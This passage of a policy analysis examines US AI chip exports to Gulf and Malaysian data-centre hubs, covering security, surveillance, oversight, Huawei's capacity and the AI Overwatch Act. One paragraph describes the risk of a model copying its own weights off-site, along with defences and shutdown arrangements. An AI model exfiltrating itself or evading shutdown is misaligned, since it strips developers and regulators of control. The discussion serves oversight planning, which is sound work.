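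Remote shut-off does much less to protect the hardware. Seized GB300s could run any model with public weights. Nvidia could refuse repairs and updates, but it could not easily disable working chips. But the UAE would have little to gain from a seizure, because Washington could end all further chip sales and freeze Emirati investments in the United States, which are worth far more than the chips. A seizure is therefore very unlikely unless relations between the two countries have already broken down.

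Quiet pressure is more plausible. A developer that got 20% of its computing power from Abu Dhabi would hesitate to refuse a request from the Emirati government, even without a threat. Officials could delay a permit, a grid connection or an engineer's visa and present the delay as routine. The Diffusion Rule's 7% cap on computing power in any one such country would have limited this leverage, but BIS has repealed that too.

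Emirati courts could also order a local subsidiary, or G42 as the landlord, to hand over customers' data. A developer that keeps all its encryption keys in the United States can truthfully say that its local staff cannot comply. That protects the data, but the staff might still face punishment.

Supporters of the Gulf projects reply that American companies will control most of the hardware. That is good protection against a Chinese customer quietly taking over a cluster, because the American operator decides who can log in. It offers less protection against pressure from the host government, which can threaten an American company's business as easily as a local one's.

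### Surveillance and repression

The Emirati government has used American expertise for surveillance before. In 2021 three former US intelligence or military personnel agreed to pay $1.68 million to settle US criminal charges over hacking services they had provided to the UAE. Reuters had reported in 2019 that the targets included activists and journalists.

Monitoring a small country takes few AI chips. By the earlier estimate, chips with a combined TPP of 12,000,000 can process about 130 billion tokens a day. Reading 10,000 tokens a day from each of the UAE's 11 million residents, or 110 billion in total, would take about 170 GB300s, costing under $8 million. The real number would depend on the model and on how much of the traffic was speech or video. But limits on large clusters cannot prevent this kind of use, and since July 2026 Emirati government agencies have been able to buy advanced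 chips without a licence.

An American developer can refuse to let police use its own models this way, and it can check for violations if it runs the service itself. But it can't stop police from using a model with public weights. Refusing would also put more revenue at risk as the developer did more business with the government.

### Who could stop a dangerous training run

AI safety laws mostly apply to the developer or to the place where it sells its model, so a developer cannot avoid them by moving a training run abroad. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever they were trained. However, neither law gives officials the right to enter a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

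The gap in oversight is wider if the developer is Emirati. G42's first 35,000 GB300s would be enough to train a very large model. If G42 did not offer the model in California or Europe, it would probably answer only to the UAE, which published a non-binding AI charter in 2024 and appears to have no law comparable to those in California and Europe. Any Emirati regulator would also have to be willing to overrule the national security adviser, who chairs G42.

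It is unclear who in Washington could order an American developer to stop a run abroad because the model was dangerous. BIS could threaten the developer's future chip supplies or forbid it to export the weights, but export law was not written for this purpose. Rozenshtein argues that Congress needs to set standards and a process if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off. In June 2026, shortly before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the government to have the power to block the deployment of models that outside testers found too dangerous. Blocking deployment might be too late if a model could do harm before its release, for example while the developer's own staff were using it to write code.

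Alignment researchers worry that a future model might act against its developer's wishes, perhaps by copying its own weights to another computer. Many defences against theft would help here too. A slow outgoing connection, for example, would delay the copying whether a spy or the model attempted it. Someone would also have to notice the problem and turn the machines off. In Abu Dhabi, the developer could do this over the network, and the local operator could cut the power. They would need to agree beforehand on who decides, because an operator that loses rent during a shutdown has a reason to delay it.

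BIS could settle some of this through its licences, by requiring a given security level, a tested shut-off procedure, or notice before any run above a certain size. Supporters of exports are right that licensing gives Washington influence it would not have if the Gulf bought Chinese chips. But BIS reduced that influence in July 2026, when it exempted G42 and the largest American companies from chip licensing in the UAE. It could still make safety a condition of keeping the exemption. It has more influence in Saudi Arabia, because Humain still needs licences for most of the chips for the site it plans with xAI.

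### Checking a pause or a limit on training

Some researchers want governments to be able to agree on a pause in training the most powerful models, or a limit on the size of training runs. Each government would have to check that the others were complying, and the size of the Gulf sites makes this harder. The table assumes, as before, that GB300s run at 16-bit precision and 40% efficiency.

| Site | GB300s | Time for a run of 10^26 operations |
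|---|---|---|
| G42's first authorisation | 35,000 | 33 days |
| First two buildings in Abu Dhabi | 80,000 | 14 days |
| Stargate UAE | 400,000 | 3 days |
| Whole 5-gigawatt campus | 2 million | 14 hours |

An inspector visiting every six months could miss dozens of such runs at Stargate UAE. Satellite images would show that the site was busy but not what it was computing. Monitoring like G42's can look for the steady load of ordinary training, but developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt millions of tasks and learn from the results. Most of that work is generating text, so from outside it looks a lot like serving customers.

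In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. An inspector would later read the records from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to show which training run each fingerprint came from. The sample can be small. Suppose a forbidden run uses 1% of a campus's 2 million chips. The chance that a sample of 230 chips includes at least one of them is

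1 − 0.99^230 ≈ 90%

This works across many sites as well as at one, provided that the inspectors have a complete list of the chips. Smuggling makes that list incomplete. CNAS's median estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. If they were all as fast as H100s and were gathered in one cluster, they would complete a run of 10^26 operations in three weeks. Chip smuggling is therefore a problem for any future agreement as well as for American export policy.

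Splitting the Abu Dhabi campus across more sites because of the war would give inspectors more work. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes the revised plan as a network of smaller, hardened sites. If the 5 gigawatts were divided into 25 sites of 200 megawatts, each could still finish a run of 10^26 operations in two weeks, so inspectors would have to monitor all of them. Every country that hosts such sites would also have to join the agreement, or at least let inspectors in.

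Hubs could make checking easier in one respect. The US government knows roughly how many chips it has licensed to the Gulf, and the governments there depend on it for more. It would have a much better chance of getting inspectors into Abu Dhabi than into Shanghai. Emirati officials might even welcome inspections if accepting them brought more chips.

### How much time a lead buys

A developer that is a year ahead of its rivals can spend some months testing a model and fixing what it finds without falling behind. People who worry about AI safety sometimes argue that exporting chips reduces this margin, because it helps the rivals catch up. If the computing power behind a rival's best models grows by a factor of g each year, and exports multiply it once by a factor of c, the leader loses about

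12 × ln(c) ÷ ln(g) months

BIS wrote in 2025 that developers were increasing their scale by "several multiples each year". If computing power grows fourfold each year, doubling a rival's computing power shortens the leader's lead by six months, and adding 20% shortens it by about seven weeks. This estimate treats computing power as the only factor, so it probably overstates the loss when the rival is also short of good researchers or data.

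The argument is strongest against large rentals to Chinese developers, which the November 2026 rule now restricts. It is much weaker against the use of Gulf chips by an American company that already leads. If OpenAI were ahead and got 20% more computing power from Abu Dhabi, its lead would grow by seven weeks, by the same formula. A rival that stole the model's weights could eliminate that lead immediately.

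A longer lead also makes the world safer only if the leader uses it for safety work. The leader could instead release its next model sooner, and American export rules do not require it to do otherwise.

### What the developers say and do

In May 2025 OpenAI presented Stargate UAE as the first project of a programme to help other countries build what it calls "democratic AI", although the UAE is a monarchy that bans political parties. Whatever OpenAI decides about its lease, its other business there is growing. In November its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Abu Dhabi's crown prince and signed four agreements (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). They cover areas including government services and education, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). Funds in the region were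 also reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20–30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). The Emirati state could therefore become OpenAI's landlord, customer and larger shareholder at once, which would make it harder for OpenAI to refuse its requests.

Microsoft has given the most detail about its chips in the UAE. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote in a November 2025 blog post that it had licences for chips equivalent to about 82,000 of Nvidia's older A100s, which have roughly the computing power of 26,000 H100s. He said Microsoft was using its chips there to provide models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, as well as its own. Taken literally, this means copies of some closed models' weights were already in the country, since a chip needs a model's weights to run it.

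xAI takes both Gulf money and Gulf computing power. When it announced a $6 billion funding round in December 2024, its investors included MGX and the sovereign funds of Qatar and Oman.

Anthropic has distinguished between accepting Gulf investment and building large training clusters in the region. In a July 2025 memo to staff that Wired published, Amodei said the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, although this would probably enrich dictators. He still opposed large training clusters in the Middle East, because authoritarian governments could use their hold on the AI supply chain to gain military power or leverage over democracies. Qatar's sovereign fund invested two months later, and MGX has since invested too.

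The distinction is reasonable, because a minority shareholder can't copy a model or cut off its electricity. But an investor can refuse to join the next funding round, and Anthropic will have to weigh that whenever it argues in Washington against sending more chips to the Gulf.

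## Do chip exports to the hubs extend American influence or weaken the controls?

The Trump administration wants other countries to build their AI on American technology, and the data centres in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh are part of that policy. Many members of Congress fear that the policy helps China. The governments that host the data centres would mostly like to buy from both the United States and China.

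### What each side wants

In July 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips to finished applications. Supporters of exports expect customers who start with American chips to find it hard to switch. Most AI programs for Nvidia's chips rely on the company's own software, CUDA, so moving a large system to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. Supporters also expect Huawei to win any customer that the United States turns away, and to use the revenue to improve its products.

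David Sacks, who helped shape the policy as White House AI adviser, applied this reasoning even to China. According to Khawam's *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026), he would rather Chinese AI ran on American chips than have China learn to make its own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a similar case to senators on 3 December 2026, arguing that older chips should be available to China so that it stays dependent on American infrastructure, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

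Restrictionists answer that computing power is what China lacks most. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025) quotes Representative Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, who wants to "starve China of the compute they need to compete". Some Chinese developers agree about the shortage. Lin Junyang, one of Alibaba's AI leaders, said that American computing power might be "one to two orders of magnitude larger than ours", according to *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) by FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports tighter controls.

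The two camps are closer on the hubs than on China. The bill Crawford supports would also let trusted American companies export to allies and partners more quickly, so most restrictionists can accept Amazon's chips in Johor. They object mainly to large sales to local companies such as G42, and to hubs where Chinese customers can rent chips or smugglers can buy them.

Host governments care more about growth and autonomy. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, says his country does not want to be a mere consumer of foreign technology. His government regards the choice of chips for its national AI project as purely commercial, according to a person familiar with its discussions who is cited in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report. That attitude makes sense for a country where American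 and Chinese companies are both major investors, though Washington and Beijing both treat the same purchase as a matter of security.

### How many AI chips Huawei can make and export

The promoters' warning about Huawei depends on whether the company has chips to sell abroad. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all of them would go to customers in China.

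Output has grown since. Khawam reports that the January 2026 rule on sales to China could let in nearly 900,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H200, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. That puts Chinese output at about 450,000 H200-equivalents. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. The 910C has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 12,000, compared with 15,800 for the H200, so

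600,000 × 12,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 456,000 H200s

The close match is partly coincidence, because the second figure leaves out Huawei's other chips and those of its Chinese rivals. Still, both figures suggest that Chinese output in 2026 is in the hundreds of thousands of H200-equivalents.

Huawei could not make enough chips to equip the Gulf. Stargate UAE alone should hold 400,000 GB300s, each of which does about 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations a second as an H200. Matching that computing power would take about 1.3 million of Huawei's 910Cs, more than twice the number it planned to make in 2026. Matching even the 35,000 GB300s that the Commerce Department authorised for G42 in November 2025 would take nearly 120,000 910Cs. Chinese developers already want more chips than they can get.

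Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the Megaspeed listing, estimates that the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The fivefold gap matches the ratio of the GB300's TPP of 60,000 to the 910C's. But the GB300 gets its high TPP from 4-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, which developers still use for much of their training, the gap is a little over threefold.

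Huawei makes up some of the difference by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of them and delivers about 290 petaflops at 16-bit precision, compared with 180 for a GB300 rack. By outside estimates it draws about 560 kilowatts, so it uses about 2.5 times as much electricity per operation as the GB300 rack. A country with cheap power might accept the higher consumption if Huawei could deliver enough systems.

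A smaller government project is much easier for Huawei to supply. Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reports that Malaysia was seriously considering Huawei hardware for a RM2 billion ($494 million) national system. If the whole budget was spent on chips at an assumed $30,000 each, Malaysia would get about 16,000, or less than 3% of Huawei's planned output of 910Cs. Huawei is also bidding to build an AI data centre for Egypt's government, and US officials have been preparing a rival offer. In June 2026, Huawei was also considering deploying its AI chips in Latin America, according to Patrick's *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (2026).

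In 2026 the evidence favours the case for restricting exports to large projects. If Washington had refused chips to G42, Huawei could not have filled most of the order. The case for allowing exports is stronger for small government systems, where a few thousand chips could establish Huawei as a supplier.

Their case may also improve with time. FDD Action cites a forecast by McGuire that China will not be able to make the equivalent of three million H200s until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Even on that forecast, China would have to multiply its output, from 450,000 in 2026, by about 1.9 each year to get there by 2029, or by 2.6 each year to get there by 2028. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, is due to go on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). If Huawei delivered 100,000 chips outside China in a year, and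 customers trained large models on them, the warning about losing the market would become much more convincing.

American sales policy also has less effect on Huawei's home market than supporters of chip exports suggest. In 2025 Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's H20, and it later reportedly required companies importing H200s to buy domestic chips as well. Huawei would therefore keep many of its Chinese customers even if Washington approved every sale.

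### Whether American chips buy influence

Washington has asked the hubs for several specific changes since 2023, with mostly good results.

| American demand | Response |
|---|---|
| G42 should stop using Huawei equipment | G42 promised to remove it in late 2023 |
| Malaysia should stop re-exports of advanced chips | Malaysia introduced export permits in July 2025 |
| Other countries should avoid Huawei's Ascend chips | Malaysia was still considering them in September 2026 |
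| Data centres should get licences for large Chinese rentals | Malaysia told operators to comply in November 2026 |

These cases support the promoters' claim that countries will change their conduct to get American chips. But G42 gave up Huawei while it still needed American licences for most of the chips it wanted. The prospect of future deliveries probably mattered more than the chips it already had, which Washington could not easily take back.

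Chips go out of date quickly, so this prospect is a strong source of influence. Three years after the H100 came out, the GB300 had nearly four times its total processing performance (TPP).

This influence seems to work best on narrow demands about chips and suppliers, which officials can check. Cases in which chips changed a hub's wider foreign policy are harder to find. The UAE supported the American war against Iran, but BIS presented the July 2026 exemption partly as a reward for that support, and the UAE had its own reasons to fear Iran. Chips do not explain everything Malaysia does either, because Washington has also threatened import restrictions (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

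Malaysia's national AI project is the best current test of this question. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced a plan to use 3,000 Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the remarks a day later. That month BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910C anywhere could violate US export rules. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the government was leaning towards the 910C but had signed nothing. On 9 December Techkoll, a Swedish site that publishes AI-written news, said in a headline that Malaysia was building two separate national systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese.

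If that is right, Malaysia may avoid choosing between American and Chinese suppliers, as most host governments want to do. It would also show that having many American chips in the country does not keep Huawei out. BIS could respond by making licences harder for Malaysian companies to get. If those companies instead keep receiving Nvidia's newest chips, other governments will conclude that they can ignore the warning about Huawei.

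Dependence can also limit what the American government does, because the Gulf states invest heavily in American AI companies and buy many of Nvidia's chips. Cutting them off would hurt American businesses too. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Hancock that he expected Nvidia to honour its Gulf contracts but pay more attention to compliance after the Megaspeed scandal. Closer compliance checks would help the government only if officials were willing to act on the findings.

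On balance, the evidence favours exporting chips with conditions. Refusing every sale would give up the influence that made G42 drop Huawei, and selling without limits would give up most of it. BIS moved a long way towards unlimited sales when it granted the UAE an exemption in July 2026. It can use its influence again in April 2027, when G42's exemption expires. Renewing that exemption without asking for anything would weaken the argument that exports extend American influence, because Washington would get nothing new in return for the chips.

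### Power shortages in the United States

Supporters of the Gulf projects often argue that American companies have to build abroad because they can't get enough electricity at home. The companies do face a shortage. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company's biggest problem was a lack of buildings with power, and that it could end up with chips it couldn't plug in.

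If American chips are sitting idle for lack of power, sending some to Abu Dhabi puts them to use sooner and takes little away from American developers. But if developers have the power and are short of chips, each chip sent abroad leaves them with one fewer. Different companies can face different shortages at the same time, so one executive's experience doesn't show which shortage is limiting the industry as a whole.

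The Gulf sites are still small compared with American demand. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, estimated that American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023 and would use 325 to 580 in 2028. Their average power use would therefore rise from 20 gigawatts (GW) to between 37 and 66 GW.

| Abu Dhabi campus | Power | Share of the American increase, 2023–2028 |
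|---|---|---|
| First two buildings | 0.2 GW | 0.4–1.2% |
| Stargate UAE | 1 GW | 2–6% |
| Whole campus | 5 GW | 11–29% |

The whole campus would therefore help substantially, but most of it is still only planned. The two buildings that Khazna finished in December 2026 could meet at most about 1% of the American increase.

Companies in the United States can also avoid some of the wait for a grid connection by generating their own power. In 2024 xAI installed its first 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in about four months, partly by using mobile gas turbines. Neighbours complained about pollution, and turbines have since become harder to get, so not every company can do the same. But even before the war with Iran, connecting a data centre took on average only about two months less in the UAE than in the United States.

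The evidence so far does not show that building in the Gulf is necessary. It may be useful, especially for companies that would otherwise wait longer than average for a grid connection, but the power shortage is a reason to build somewhere with spare power, which could be Canada or Norway. The case for the Gulf would be much stronger if American developers had large numbers of chips sitting idle for a year or more while new Gulf sites were already running.

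### How much of the world's computing power the hubs hold

There is no official count of the world's AI chips. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that their combined computing power exceeded that of 15 million H100s and had been growing about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, it would equal that of about 50 million H100s by the end of 2026. The table compares the hubs with that total, counting each GB300 as 2.5 H100s.

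| Location | Basis of the estimate | H100s or equivalent | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Half of 1,400 MW used for H100s | 420,000 | 0.8% |
| Singapore | About 1% of Nvidia's chips in 2025 | Up to 500,000 | Up to 1% |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Approvals for G42, Humain and Microsoft in 2025 | 200,000 | 0.4% |

Together the hubs probably hold around 2% of the world's AI computing power. The figure for the Gulf may be too high, because some of the approved chips may not have arrived, or too low, because other American companies have been free to import more since July. The estimate for Malaysia would rise to 2.8% if its data centres used all their power for GB300s, which they certainly do not. A total above 5% is therefore very unlikely.

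Given that size, the restrictionists' fear that Washington is moving a strategic asset abroad is exaggerated for now, because almost all the world's AI chips are elsewhere. Stargate UAE would add about 2% if it were finished today, and its share will be smaller by the time it opens if construction continues elsewhere. However, national shares can understate the importance of a single large cluster, since a site the size of Stargate UAE would be enough to train a frontier model.

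The hubs look much bigger relative to China's own supply. The middle estimate of Chinese rentals in Malaysia, 110,000 H100s, equals about a quarter of the AI computing power that Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. The median estimate of smuggling in 2024, 140,000 chips, equals nearly a third of that output if the chips were as fast as H100s. Both estimates are rough, but chips that hardly affect the American lead can make a large difference to Chinese developers. Direct sales currently add little to these channels because Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China, even under licence (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

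This is the best evidence for the restrictionists' claim that the hubs leak computing power to China. An audit of Malaysian data centres could weaken that claim if it found that Chinese customers rent only 32,000 H100s, the low estimate, which would equal about 7% of China's expected output. The fear of moving a strategic asset to the Gulf would become more reasonable if a leading American developer came to rely on the region for at least a tenth of its computing power.

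### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress has been trying to take some of these decisions away from the president. Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, soon after Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. The committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026.

Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have to notify two congressional committees at least 30 days before approving a licence to export chips like the H200 to China or another "country of concern", such as Russia or Iran. Congress could then block the sale by joint resolution. The department would have to refuse licences to export more powerful chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell line, to those countries.

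Mast borrowed the 30-day review from the law on arms sales. Congress would struggle to block an export this way, because the president can veto a joint resolution and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Khawam counts about 300 attempts to block arms sales by this method, none of which succeeded. Congress has had more influence over arms sales through informal talks, because the State Department usually delays a sale when a senior member of the relevant committee objects. Congress could gain similar influence over chips if Commerce did the same, but the bill cannot guarantee that.

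Sacks endorsed a claim that the bill attacks presidential authority. Senator Jim Banks, the Republican who leads the Senate version with the Democrat Elizabeth Warren, says instead that it writes Trump's own policy into law. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reports his July statement that he had added it to the Senate's annual defence bill. Congress has passed such a bill every year for more than half a century, so adding a measure to it is a good way to pass the measure.

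The House passed its version of the defence bill by only 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in protest at the war with Iran, according to Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported that month that China also objected to the chip measures.

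The Megaspeed scandal then gave the chip measures new momentum. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chair whose agreement the measures needed, approved adding the Overwatch Act to the final defence bill. He also accepted the Chip Security Act, which deals with tracking chips, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. House Republicans released the text on 8 December. The House could vote that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). The Senate would also have to pass the bill and Trump sign it, so none of the three measures was law on 9 December.

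McGuire says the December text bans Blackwell exports to China for 18 months and requires Commerce to introduce licensing for remote access. BIS already refuses to license Blackwells for China, so the ban would change little at first. It would mainly stop Trump from offering those chips to Xi Jinping in trade talks before about mid-2028. The remote-access provision could matter more to the hubs, because BIS can withdraw its November 2026 rule at any time but cannot repeal a law.

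The 30-day review would not cover ordinary sales to G42 or Humain, since neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia is a country of concern under the bill. It could still apply to some sales in Johor, because the bill as introduced also covered companies abroad whose ultimate owners are in China, according to Digital Policy Alert. Sales to a Chinese-owned data centre in Johor would then need the same approval as sales to one in Shanghai.

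The bill could make it easier for American cloud companies to build in the hubs. Its January version exempted companies that met security and ownership standards from some licensing outside the countries of concern, provided they kept ownership and control of the chips. If that exemption becomes law, Amazon could more easily send chips to Riyadh, where it still appears to need licences. The exemption would not cover Humain, so Saudi Arabia would have more reason to let American companies own the chips in its data centres.
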